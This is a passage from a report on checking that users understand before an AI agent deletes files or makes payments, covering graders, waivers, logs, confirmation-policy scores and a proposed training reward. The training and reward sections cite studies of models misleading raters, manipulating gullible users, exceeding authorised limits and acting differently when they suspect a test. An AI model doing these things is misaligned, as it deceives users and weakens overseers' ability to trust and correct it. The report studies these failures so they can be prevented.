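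| Grader | Passes those who understand | Passes those who don't | Chance of understanding after a pass | Understand but fail, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95% | 20% | 92% | 35 |
| Lenient | 99% | 60% | 79% | 7 |
| Strict | 85% | 5% | 98% | 105 |

Users would probably prefer the lenient grader, because it would rarely make people who understand answer again. But a pass from it raises the developer's estimate that a user understood from 70% to only 79%. The strict grader makes 105 people who understand answer a second question, which takes each of them perhaps half a minute.

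Reducing wrong passes helps far more than reducing wrong failures. Passing everyone who understood would raise the original check's 91.7% only to 92.1%, while halving its rate of wrong passes to 10% would raise it to 95.7%. *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* (2026), which compared models with cancer doctors as raters of educational videos, gives similar advice. When a wrong pass is the more harmful error, it recommends choosing a model for how reliably it rejects bad material, rather than for overall accuracy, and setting a cautious threshold.

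A pass is also weaker evidence of understanding when the misunderstanding is common. If only 30% of people understood the deletion beforehand, someone who passed the original check would have just a 67% chance of having understood it. Facts that most people get wrong are therefore worth testing twice.

Allowing retries also makes a pass weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose everyone who fails gets up to two more tries, the explanations teach them nothing, and people who don't understand have an independent 20% chance of passing each time. Then 146 of the 300 people who don't understand will pass, and someone who passes has only an 83% chance of understanding. Good explanations would raise that figure, but the developer has to show that they do.

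### What to do with each result

| Result | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The person understands and wants the action | Carries out exactly what they approved, after checking that nothing has changed |
| The person understands and declines | Does nothing, and mentions the reversible alternative once if it hasn't already |
| One fact is wrong | Explains it, asks a new question, then asks again whether to go ahead |
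| One fact is missing or unclear | Asks about it |
| A fact is still wrong after two explanations | Doesn't act, rechecks the fact, and offers the reversible alternative, a delay or a second person |
| The person refuses to answer | Offers the reversible alternative, or lets them skip the question if only they would bear the loss |
| There is an emergency | Takes a reversible step that stops the harm, and keeps any question to one sentence |

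After correcting a user's misunderstanding, the agent has to ask for the decision again, because the first yes was based on a false belief. It shouldn't argue if the user says no. A user who understands the deletion and still declines doesn't have to give a reason.

When a person keeps giving the "wrong" answer, the agent may be mistaken. A bookkeeper who insists that IT copies the folder every Friday may know about a drive that the agent can't see. The limit of two explanations is a judgement, but after two, rechecking the evidence is more likely to help than explaining again.

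If the disagreement remains, archiving the folder usually gives the bookkeeper the space they wanted. A delay is the next best choice, provided someone uses the time to try to resolve the disagreement. For example, the agent could hide the folder, tell the four colleagues, and ask the bookkeeper again in 30 days.

A second person helps if they know something the first doesn't. Citibank's three reviewers all wrongly believed that the principal would go to an internal wash account, so the agent should send the question about the backup to someone in IT, not to another bookkeeper. It should ask that person what they expect to happen before showing them the first person's answer.

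#### Emergencies

Suppose someone is using a stolen password to copy a company's customer records. The agent can suspend the account at once, since the company can restore it in minutes, and any discussion of deleting it can wait. In some emergencies, no reversible step is available. If a thief has a laptop full of customer data, wiping it remotely may be the only protection left. The agent should then state the largest loss, such as "anything saved only on this laptop will be gone", and go ahead if the user clearly says yes.

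Fraudsters often invent emergencies to rush people into sending money. A claim that a payment is urgent is therefore a weak reason to skip the check, and sometimes a good reason to add one.

### Whether people may skip the check

The bookkeeper might reply, "I know what I'm doing, just delete it." There is a good case for letting them skip the question. Competent adults can throw out their own photographs without explaining themselves, and people who already know the answer learn nothing from being asked. Sreenivasan's argument about trial participants who decline to hear the details applies here too. People who can't skip one question may also switch off the agent's safeguards, as many users of Claude Code have done with permission prompts.

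A bookkeeper who is sure but wrong about the backup will skip the question because of the same belief that would have made them fail it. Skipping would also become a habit, much like clicking "Approve".

These objections are good reasons to limit the waiver but not to forbid it. A person can skip the question without skipping the main facts, which Dougherty thinks they still need to know. The agent could therefore write:

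> You can skip the question. Nobody will be able to restore these files, and archiving them would free up the same space.
>
> Archive instead / Skip and delete / Cancel

A waiver should cover only one action, and the log should record a skipped check as skipped, not passed. The bookkeeper can't waive a check that protects the four colleagues. For company data, the employer may reasonably remove the option to waive checks.

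A waiver may not protect the company that provides the agent either. A June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which covers agents that act for consumers, would forbid agents to act in ways that cause reasonably foreseeable harm to the user or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent" could waive those duties. If that became law, the duties would still apply after a user pressed "Skip and delete" to bypass the question.

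### Answers that someone else wrote

Software can easily detect an answer that the user copied from the approval screen, and the grader should mark it "unclear".

Answers from another AI are harder to deal with. The bookkeeper could paste the question into a chatbot and get a fluent, correct reply. The agent can't reliably tell such a reply from a careful person's own words, and many people have good reasons to use AI, such as translating their answer or fixing their spelling. It's better to ask something a chatbot can't answer from the screen alone, such as which colleague is most likely to need the folder this month. If the answer is wrong or evasive and the potential loss is very large, a phone call is justified before the agent acts. For smaller losses, the developer may have to accept that some people will cheat a check meant to protect them.

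Sometimes no person is involved, because the user has let a second agent handle prompts from the first. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes that when one agent accepts another's terms of use, it should record whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. This record would be more informative than a bare acceptance, but it contains the agent's own account of its understanding, and the person it acts for may never have seen the terms. A comprehension check has to reach that person through a channel where the second agent can't answer for them.

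### Language and disability

Grading people on their own words puts those who write in a second language at a disadvantage. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on 180 student responses, with variations such as grammar errors and non-native phrasing. The models took 1.35 and 0.90 points off essays for non-native phrasing, despite instructions not to let style affect the marks. They showed little bias in mathematics and programming.

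Checking an answer for key facts is probably more like marking mathematics than marking an essay, because the grader doesn't judge the writing. The developer should still test the grader on pairs of answers with the same meaning, one fluent and one not, because telling a grader to be fair evidently isn't enough.

Graders can also be too generous. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu of 880 English essays by native speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model gave all four groups higher marks than human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers. A generous grade may lead an agent to delete a non-native speaker's files based on an answer they didn't mean, which is worse than the time they lose to a harsh grade. Graders should mark an answer "unclear" when its grammar makes it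 ambiguous.

The simplest remedy is to let people read the facts and answer in the language they know best. They should also be able to speak instead of typing, or choose from a list if they find it hard to put things into words. The agent can offer these choices to everyone, so nobody has to disclose a disability to get them. People who use a screen reader need every fact in text. The agent shouldn't treat a slow answer as a wrong one. Someone with a cognitive disability may want a relative or colleague to help. The helper can explain the deletion as often as necessary, but the person deciding should give the answer.

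### What to record

Kadaboina built a system that recorded exactly which version of a company's terms of service each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records were strong evidence that people had accepted the terms, but they didn't show whether people had understood them. A signed authorisation also doesn't show whether the signer understood it.

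The log of a comprehension check can contain much better evidence. It should include:

- the exact action and targets, and what the software then did
- the key facts, with the source and time of each
- the screen, the questions and the person's full replies
- the marks, the quotations behind them and any corrections
- the final decision, and whether the person skipped the check or had help

The software should store this so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and delete it once a dispute is unlikely, because the replies may contain private information.

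Such a log records what someone using the account wrote, which is good evidence of what they expected to happen. It can't show that they understood facts nobody asked about, or that they were entitled to decide for their colleagues. The grader's marks are weaker evidence than the replies. With the figures used earlier, 60 of every 725 passes would go to people who hadn't understood, so a company that treats a pass as proof of understanding would sometimes blame users for its grader's mistakes.

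Disputes over purchases usually involve several companies' records. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links these records. Luitel proposes that the provider turn the request into limits, such as "no purchase", for the user to approve. A signed record of those limits and a shared reference number would accompany the task, so the shop could check the limits before taking the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already does some of this but doesn't settle who bears the loss.

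The AI AGENT Act would address part of the problem. It would let people delegate their access to large online platforms to registered agents, which would have to keep real-time records of their actions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for verifying what a user had delegated. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It seems to have gone no further by early December.

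According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the duties in the bill include following the user's instructions and taking the care a prudent person would. They don't include checking what the user understood. The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent with valid credentials does something the user never authorised. Luitel adds that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the final charge. A provider could therefore keep every record the bill requires and still be unable to show what the user thought they were approving.

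## Training a model to run the check

Software can store the key facts and apply the marking rules, but a model has to hold the conversation. It has to notice an odd remark about laptops, explain only what the bookkeeper got wrong, and stop once the bookkeeper understands. No developer seems to have published results from training a model to do all of this. Developers have trained models to ask for approval at the right moments, which is much easier.

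### Confirmation policies

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to ask the user before it finalised anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. It asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, and in at least 99.9% of critical cases such as payments. OpenAI thought the 91.0% figure understated how often the agent asked when it should have, because many apparent failures were errors in the test.

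OpenAI's newer models learn to follow a written confirmation policy. OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, developers can add their own, and the model receives both as instructions. OpenAI can therefore change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI scores how well its models do this when they operate a computer:

| Model | Payments | High-stakes messages | Confirmations in general |
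|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The scores have barely moved over five models. For payments and important messages there is almost no room left to improve.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often things went wrong rather than how often the model asked. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely.

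| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, any unintended outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The written policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. Astra made far fewer mistakes to begin with, so the policy had less to prevent.

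OpenAI wrote a separate policy for dots, its always-on agents. Testers found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation and handled sensitive information, and OpenAI revised the policy. The revision helped in the cases OpenAI retested, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

None of these figures measures whether users understood what they approved. Both tests would presumably count a confirmed purchase as a success even if the user misunderstood the refund terms.

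A model that asks before every action could also do well on a test of whether it asks when it should. GPT-6 Astra asks more questions than earlier models, and OpenAI's guide for developers, *Using GPT-6*, has advice on "unnecessary approval pauses". One suggested prompt tells the model to do all the preparation first, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". That is good advice for a comprehension check too, because by then the agent can show the user the actual effects.

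But the same prompt tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or approval flows because of hypothetical risks. A developer who pastes it in to stop needless questions could also stop the model from checking that users understood. Another of the guide's prompts makes an exception for steps that are "clearly destructive or irreversible", which developers should keep.

### What chatbots do when nobody tells them to check

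Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, asked four chatbots about six cancer operations. Each prompt named the cancer and the operation and asked for "all the information I need to consent for this procedure". Three surgeons rated the 24 replies.

Only one reply contained anything like a check of understanding, when ChatGPT offered to help the user understand their pathology results. Gemini's replies still averaged 72.3 out of 80 for quality, so a model can explain an operation well without checking whether the user understood.

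The study suggests that a developer who wants a check has to ask for one. It doesn't show that the chatbots were incapable of checking, because they could reply only once and the prompts requested information. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier.

#### Trials with patients

*Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, most of which did not involve patients. It describes results from three randomised trials, but only one of those results concerns patients' own comprehension. In that trial, some patients due to have coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, could ask GPT-3 questions. They understood the risks significantly better than patients who had the usual talk with a doctor, and both groups were about equally satisfied.

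In a trial with vasectomy patients, some used GPT-4 before their appointment. Clinicians rated these patients' understanding at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for the others, and their consultations were about three minutes shorter. But a clinician's impression is weaker evidence than a test, especially if the clinician knew who had used the chatbot.

The remaining trial, *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, was a small pilot. The researchers hoped to improve understanding as well as reduce anxiety, but the review gives results for anxiety and satisfaction, both of which were better with ChatGPT. The pilot counted only patients who had the operation and completed every measure, so its results could overstate the chatbot's benefit if unhappy patients dropped out.

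There is some evidence that people understand more when they can question a model. But a bookkeeper who is sure that IT has a backup has no reason to ask about it, so the agent has the harder job of asking the questions itself.

Having a model rewrite the consent form looks less promising. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, studies of AI-written documents in plastic, oral and general surgery didn't show better comprehension. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model's edits made the text easier to read, but reviewers thought they made the descriptions of the risks worse. A developer who rewards a model for simple wording may therefore teach it to leave out difficult facts.

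### Trying written instructions first

A developer can add the check to the confirmation policy and test it before training anything. For deleting shared files, the policy might require the agent to ask what the user expects to happen to their colleagues' files, without hinting at the answer, and to ask again in a different way after correcting a user's mistake. This takes very little work, and the improvement in Sol's transactions shows how much written rules can achieve.

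Training a model to be careful may not work better than prompting it well. OpenAI used to rely on extra cautious prompting to stop its models from overwriting users' work, then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the prompting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both models scored 0.44 when they also had to finish the task correctly.

Instructions probably won't be enough where the check depends on judgement, because a policy can't list every odd belief a user might mention. Training can give the model practice with thousands of conversations where users mention such beliefs.

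### A proposed training procedure

Nobody seems to have tested the following proposal as a whole. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Researchers have already trained models this way to ask clarifying questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for well-timed questions about what the user wants. The trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the original model's, and its conversations were shorter. But a clarifying question fills a gap in what the agent knows, while a comprehension check looks for a gap in what the user knows. The procedure therefore needs users who are wrong about something:

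1. The developer builds a task with known effects, such as a copy of an office server with a shared folder, its sharing settings and a backup system. Each task has a twin, with one difference that changes the right decision.
2. The developer writes a profile for a simulated user, which is another model playing a person. The profile gives the user's aims, what they know, one or more false beliefs and the reasons for them. The agent never sees it.
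3. The agent proposes the deletion, shows the approval screen and asks what it likes. The simulated user answers and then decides.
4. A separate examiner tests the simulated user on the key facts, with new questions that the agent hasn't seen.
5. Software gives a fresh copy of the same simulated user all the true facts and records what it decides. This is the informed decision.
6. Software scores the conversation, and training updates the agent.

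OpenAI tested the automated reviewer for dots with something like the twins in step 1. It edited recorded sessions so that the user no longer allowed an action, for example by removing the part of a message that gave permission. It also measured how often the reviewer blocked unedited requests, so that a reviewer that blocked everything would score poorly.

The examiner in step 4 should work only from the verified facts. If it invented a backup that doesn't exist, for example, it would reward the agent for teaching the user something false. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that GPT-4's questions about cancer trials agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time, but that the model made errors when it went beyond the source text.

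#### The reward

A simple version of the score is:

*R* = *U* + *wD* − 0.1*T* − 0.3*G*

- *U* is the share of key facts that the simulated user gets right in the examiner's test.
- *D* is 1 if the user's decision matches the informed decision, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *w* is how much the decision matters.
- *T* is the length of the check in minutes.
- *G* is the number of key facts that the agent gives away in its questions.

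Explaining a fact after the user gets it wrong doesn't count towards *G*. The average in *U* could be high despite one serious mistake, but it is used only for training. Real users still have to get every tested fact right.

Suppose the simulated bookkeeper knows that the colleagues will lose their files and that the tax records are in the folder, but wrongly believes that IT has a backup. If the bookkeeper knew there was no backup, they would archive the folder. The twin has the same belief but has already saved everything the office needs elsewhere, so the twin would delete the folder even knowing there was no backup.

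Consider three ways the agent could handle this:

- It asks what a colleague could do on Monday if they needed a file. The bookkeeper expects IT to restore it, so the agent explains that there is no backup and asks about an auditor's visit. The bookkeeper now gets it right and archives the folder.
- It asks, "You understand that nobody can restore these files, don't you?" The bookkeeper says yes, still expecting IT to find a copy somewhere, and deletes the folder.
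- It warns that deleting shared folders often ends in disaster. The bookkeeper takes fright and archives the folder without learning anything about the backup.

With *w* set to 1, the scores are:

| What the agent does | *U* | *D* | *T* | *G* | Score | Score with the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about a situation | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Asks a leading question | 0.67 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
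| Frightens the bookkeeper | 0.67 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.64 | 0.64 |

The proper check scores 1.90 with both the bookkeeper and the twin. Frightening the bookkeeper scores 1.64, not far below, because it happens to produce the right decision, which is to archive. If archiving were right for every simulated user, the agent could learn to frighten people. But the twin has good reason to delete its folder and archives it when frightened, which lowers the average score for frightening users to 1.14.

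Luck can also distort the scores. A simulated user might guess the examiner's answers after a useless conversation, and training would then reinforce that conversation. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) handles a similar problem by finding the sequence of actions, such as asking or answering, that does best on average over many runs, and training only on a conversation that follows that sequence. Averaging over several runs with each twin should work here too.

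#### When the agent should stay silent

The score also affects how often the agent asks. An agent that says nothing scores 2.00 when the user has no false belief. Saying nothing to the bookkeeper and the twin scores 1.17 on average, because both stay wrong about the backup and the bookkeeper deletes the folder. A one-minute check scores 1.90 with every user. Asking scores higher than saying nothing only when the chance of such a false belief is above 12%.

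That threshold might be fine for a folder of old drafts, but it is much too high for a company's only database. Raising *w* to 10 lowers it to about 2%. Developers should set *w* according to the possible loss. They should also include many simulated users who already understand, or the agent won't learn when to skip the check.

All of these weights are invented, and a developer would have to adjust them after seeing what the agent learns.

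### How the reward can go wrong

#### Rewarding approval teaches persuasion

The worst mistake would be to reward the agent when the user says yes. A reward for finishing tasks can do this indirectly, since the agent can't finish a deletion that the user refuses.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the danger of training models to give answers that people rate highly. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people who judged the answers in a few minutes accepted wrong ones more often than before. The increase was about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programs.

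Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. An agent rewarded for approvals could likewise learn which users never question a deletion. A good average score could hide this, so developers should check the results for gullible users separately.

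Developers have since made some progress in reducing misleading behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty.

Another approach is to reward honesty separately. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, a model reports whether it broke its instructions, and an honest admission raises its reward. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. After each training conversation, the agent could report whether it had left out a fact or pressed the user towards an answer. This would catch only pressure the agent recognises, so it could supplement the twins but not replace them.

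#### Fixed questions teach coaching

If the examiner always asks what a colleague could do on Monday, the agent will learn to tell users the answer to that question. Scores would rise, but users might still wrongly think that IT could restore the files for an auditor. Similarly, patients who retake the same quiz can score higher without understanding more.

The closest match to this part of the reward is in research on AI tutors. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues trained a tutor on conversations with a simulated student. The tutor's reward depended on whether the student could solve the problem afterwards and on whether the tutor had taught well without giving the solution away. These aims conflict, because telling the student the solution is a quick way to get a correct answer. A developer who sets the penalty on *G* too high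 may similarly get an agent that avoids stating the facts plainly.

The examiner should therefore keep changing its questions and leave some kinds of situation out of training. If users do well on questions about Monday's colleague but badly on questions about an auditor they have never heard of, the agent has been coaching them. The examiner should also be a different model from the agent, or at least have separate instructions, so that the two are less likely to share a mistake about what counts as understanding.

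A model's explanations can become harder to check as the model improves. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that training a model only to get school maths problems right made its solutions harder for people to follow. When they trained it to write solutions that a smaller model could check, people became better at judging them. The same method also produced a "sneaky" model whose wrong solutions people found harder to catch.

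For a comprehension check, this suggests using weaker models as some of the simulated users, because an explanation that only a very capable model can follow won't help a bookkeeper in a hurry.

#### Simulated users learn too easily

Some evidence suggests that training with simulated users carries over to people. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, trained a model to choose replies that would help later in a conversation, using simulated user responses to estimate how much each reply would help. In a study with 201 people, mostly on writing tasks, users were more satisfied and spent about 10% less time than with an ordinary model. But users can be satisfied without understanding, and people writing a document are usually paying attention, while people approving an agent's action may not be.

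A model playing the bookkeeper will tend to read every word, accept a correction at once and remember it perfectly. It also knows more than the person it plays, so it may answer the examiner from its own knowledge. An agent trained on such users would learn that one clear sentence is enough to make a user understand.

Real people are harder to teach, as the surgical trial of teach-back found. If simulated users get almost everything right after one explanation, the simulation is too easy. The developer can make it more realistic in several ways:

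- Give each false belief a reason, and let the user abandon it only when the agent deals with that reason. A bookkeeper who remembers IT restoring a file last year needs to hear why this folder is different.
- Make some users skim, copy from the screen, or say "yes, fine" to everything.
- Include some users who are right when the agent is wrong.
- Base the profiles on mistakes that real users have made, and compare how often real and simulated users recover from them.

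The training should also include long sessions. OpenAI tested dots on a series of related tasks in which the limits of what the user had authorised often changed without the user saying so. The agent went moderately beyond those limits in 8.6% of cases when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. An agent that checks understanding well in a two-minute simulation may do it badly after an afternoon's work, when it has to remember which folder the bookkeeper already explained.

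The agent may also notice that its users are simulated. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.8% of the tasks. An agent that recognises simulated users could learn to question them carefully and rush real ones. More realistic profiles would make simulated users harder to recognise, but a developer can't rule out this behaviour without comparing how the agent talks to simulated users and to real ones.

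## Measuring whether the check works

A comprehension check works if people refuse the actions they would refuse if they knew all the facts, and approve the rest. To measure this, a developer has to show people good and bad proposals and count how many of each they approve. Training scores from simulated users and OpenAI's confirmation scores can't establish whether a check works.

### Why one approval rate isn't enough

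The unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of good proposals that people approve, are each of little use without the other. A developer could cut the unsafe approval rate to zero by making the "Approve" button impossible to find, but the legitimate approval rate would then be zero too.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for yes-or-no judgements, turns the two rates into measures of sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how well people tell good proposals from bad ones. Bias (*c*) is how far they lean towards one answer whatever the proposal. If *L* is the legitimate approval rate and *U* the unsafe one:

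*d′* = *z*(*L*) − *z*(*U*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*L*) + *z*(*U*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone with a *d′* of 0 approves good and bad proposals equally often. A negative *c* means a person leans towards approving.

The ten-second wait that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested cut approvals of dangerous and harmless requests by about the same amount. Users' sensitivity to the difference hardly changed, from 0.15 to 0.17, while their bias shifted towards refusing, from −0.10 to 0.79.

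Hossain and colleagues published enough counts to do the same for the four approval screens they compared. They don't report sensitivity themselves, so the figures below are new calculations from their counts. With the short description, volunteers approved 110 of 120 legitimate proposals and 66 of 120 unsafe ones:

*d′* = *z*(110/120) − *z*(66/120) = 1.383 − 0.126 = 1.257

| Interface | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
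|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Description and exact details | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| The same, plus the restriction and a full log | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 1.77 | −0.19 |

Sensitivity rises at every step, but this is weak evidence that the extra facts helped people judge the proposals. The calculation treats the 240 decisions per interface as independent, although 20 people made 12 each, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, the 95% interval for the rise in sensitivity from 1.26 to 1.77 runs from just below zero to about 1.1. The change in bias is much clearer, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.84. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that showing more facts makes people cautious than that it improves their judgment.

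### When bad proposals are rare

Half of the proposals in that study were bad. In ordinary use, perhaps one in 200 would be, and people behave differently when there is rarely anything to find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches for weapons in bag X-rays and signs of disease in medical scans. Each compared searches where the target was present about half the time with searches where it was present in at most 30% of cases, usually 2% to 5%.

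When targets were rare in picture searches, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present. The average shift in bias was 1.80 standard deviations, but smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which suggests that this figure is too high. Sensitivity didn't reliably change, and professionals seemed to shift about as much as novices. Reading an approval screen differs from searching a picture, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment also refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of harmless ones grew.

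Claude Code's users approve 97% of all prompts. If people using the ledger came to approve legitimate proposals at that rate and kept their sensitivity of 1.77, they would approve about 54% of unsafe proposals, instead of the 24% in the study. With the short description, people would approve about 73%. The ledger would still be better, but the rate of unsafe approvals would be more than double the 24% a developer might have promised.

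### What the other measures miss

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | Share of unsafe and of legitimate proposals that people approve | Why they approved or refused |
| Understanding | Share of people who get every key fact right on questions that the check didn't use | Whether they acted on what they knew |
| Confidence | How sure people were, separately for right and wrong decisions | What they were wrong about |
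| Time | Median time from the prompt to the decision, including corrections | Whether they spent it reading |
| Workload | A questionnaire, plus reaction times | Whether the effort did any good |
| Abandonment | Share who give up, skip the check or turn it off | Whether they were right to |
| Later regret | Share who would decide differently once they know the outcome | Losses that nobody has noticed yet |

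Researchers often assess people's confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong, so lower is better. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the score was 0.210 with the short description and 0.143 with the ledger.

But the score also falls when people are right more often. If everyone in each group had always stated a confidence equal to that group's overall accuracy, the groups would have scored about 0.216 and 0.155. That difference is about nine-tenths of the actual improvement, so there is little sign that people using the ledger were better at telling which of their decisions were wrong. Average confidence in wrong approvals is more informative. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used it to find that their clearer record made people more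 confident in the errors they accepted.

A bad check can look good if the developer leaves out the people who abandon it. Suppose 100 people start a check, 20 give up, and 76 of the other 80 answer correctly. The developer could report that 95% of those who finished understood, or that 76% of those who started did. The second figure is safer, because the 20 who left may have turned the check off or deleted the folder some other way. It also helps to know what they were trying to do, because giving up may have kept them from a useful deletion or saved them from a mistaken one.

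Regret takes longer to measure because people can't regret a loss they haven't discovered. A bookkeeper may not notice that last year's tax records are gone until an audit. A developer can get an early estimate by showing people all the facts right after they decide, before the software acts, and asking whether they want to change their minds. The developer can ask again a month later, and should also ask whether people regret the decision or only the result, because a well-informed choice can turn out badly.

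### Learning from studies of programmers

Two 2026 studies of programming with AI are good models for measuring understanding and workload. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the student had to write the code. The students didn't know they would be asked questions afterwards.

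Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it. Some questions were about what the code contained, and others were about what a piece of it was for or how the page would change if someone altered it. A model wrote the questions or filled in templates that an engineer had reviewed. To check whether the wording gave the answers away, the researchers had two students answer 12 trial questions about code they had never seen. They got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

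The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they understood their code less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Task performance was a poor guide to understanding. Adding it to a statistical model raised the explained variation in comprehension scores from 40% to just 42%. Students with the agent recognised that they understood less but still preferred it. A developer who measured only task completion and user satisfaction would have missed the problem.

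A later practical task also measures things other than understanding. When the students had to add features to their games without the agent, the two groups did about equally well. Those who had used the agent started with better code, which seems to have made up for understanding it less. Similarly, accidental deletions might drop only because the agent has got better at choosing folders.

Balepur and colleagues also compared ways of reviewing the agent's edits. Seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who let changes through automatically. But the file-by-file group started out knowing more about web programming, which may explain the whole difference. Separating the effect of the review method from that of prior knowledge would require random assignment.

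Workload is worth measuring without relying on people's own ratings. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read six short programs, three of them with help from a chatbot. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed, and the student pressed a button. People respond more slowly when their minds are busy. Reaction times were 11.2% longer with the chatbot, but students' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly.

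The quiz in the same study was so easy that scores had little room to improve in either condition. Average scores were 3.22 out of 4 with the chatbot and 3.23 without it, and about half of the quizzes were perfect. To avoid this, a developer should first try the questions on a few people who see a plain dialog, and replace any that nearly everyone gets right.

Hossain and colleagues measured workload only with a questionnaire. On its 100-point scale, workload averaged 27.3 with the short description, 44.3 with the log and 43.0 with the ledger. The facts evidently take effort to read however a designer arranges them, and people may turn off a demanding screen if they see it often.

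### A trial that could settle the matter

Researchers have mostly tested screens, questions and teach-back separately, on different people making different decisions. A single trial could compare them by assigning each participant at random to one of four groups:

- a plain dialog that names the action
- a screen that shows its consequences
- the same screen, followed by one or two questions
- the same screen, followed by teach-back

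The second group and the last two see the same screen, so any difference between them comes from the questions and the corrections that follow. An automated reviewer also judges every proposal, but its verdicts have no effect during the trial. Afterwards, the researchers can count the bad proposals that people caught and the reviewer missed. If there are hardly any, the check isn't worth people's time, even if their scores are high.

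Before the trial, participants say which of their files they need and who may see them. Each bad proposal differs from a legitimate one in a single key fact. For example, a folder may or may not have a backup, or an invoice may go to the accountant or to a stranger with a similar name. If the bad proposals also looked odd in other ways, people could refuse them without understanding that fact. Each participant gets one of the two versions at random.

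The trial should last about two weeks, because a half-hour laboratory session might end before habituation has its full effect. The agent should do the participants' ordinary chores and show many routine prompts for every check. The researchers can then compare results from the first days with those from the last.

Participants need something of their own at stake, such as their photographs or money they have earned in the study, or they may be less careful than usual. The software must never carry out a bad proposal, whatever the participant answers. Participants should agree beforehand to a study that includes test proposals, but they should be told which ones were tests only afterwards.

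Finally, the researchers should publish their main measures and analysis plan before the study starts, which Hossain and colleagues didn't do. They should also analyze all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who quit.

### How many people it needs

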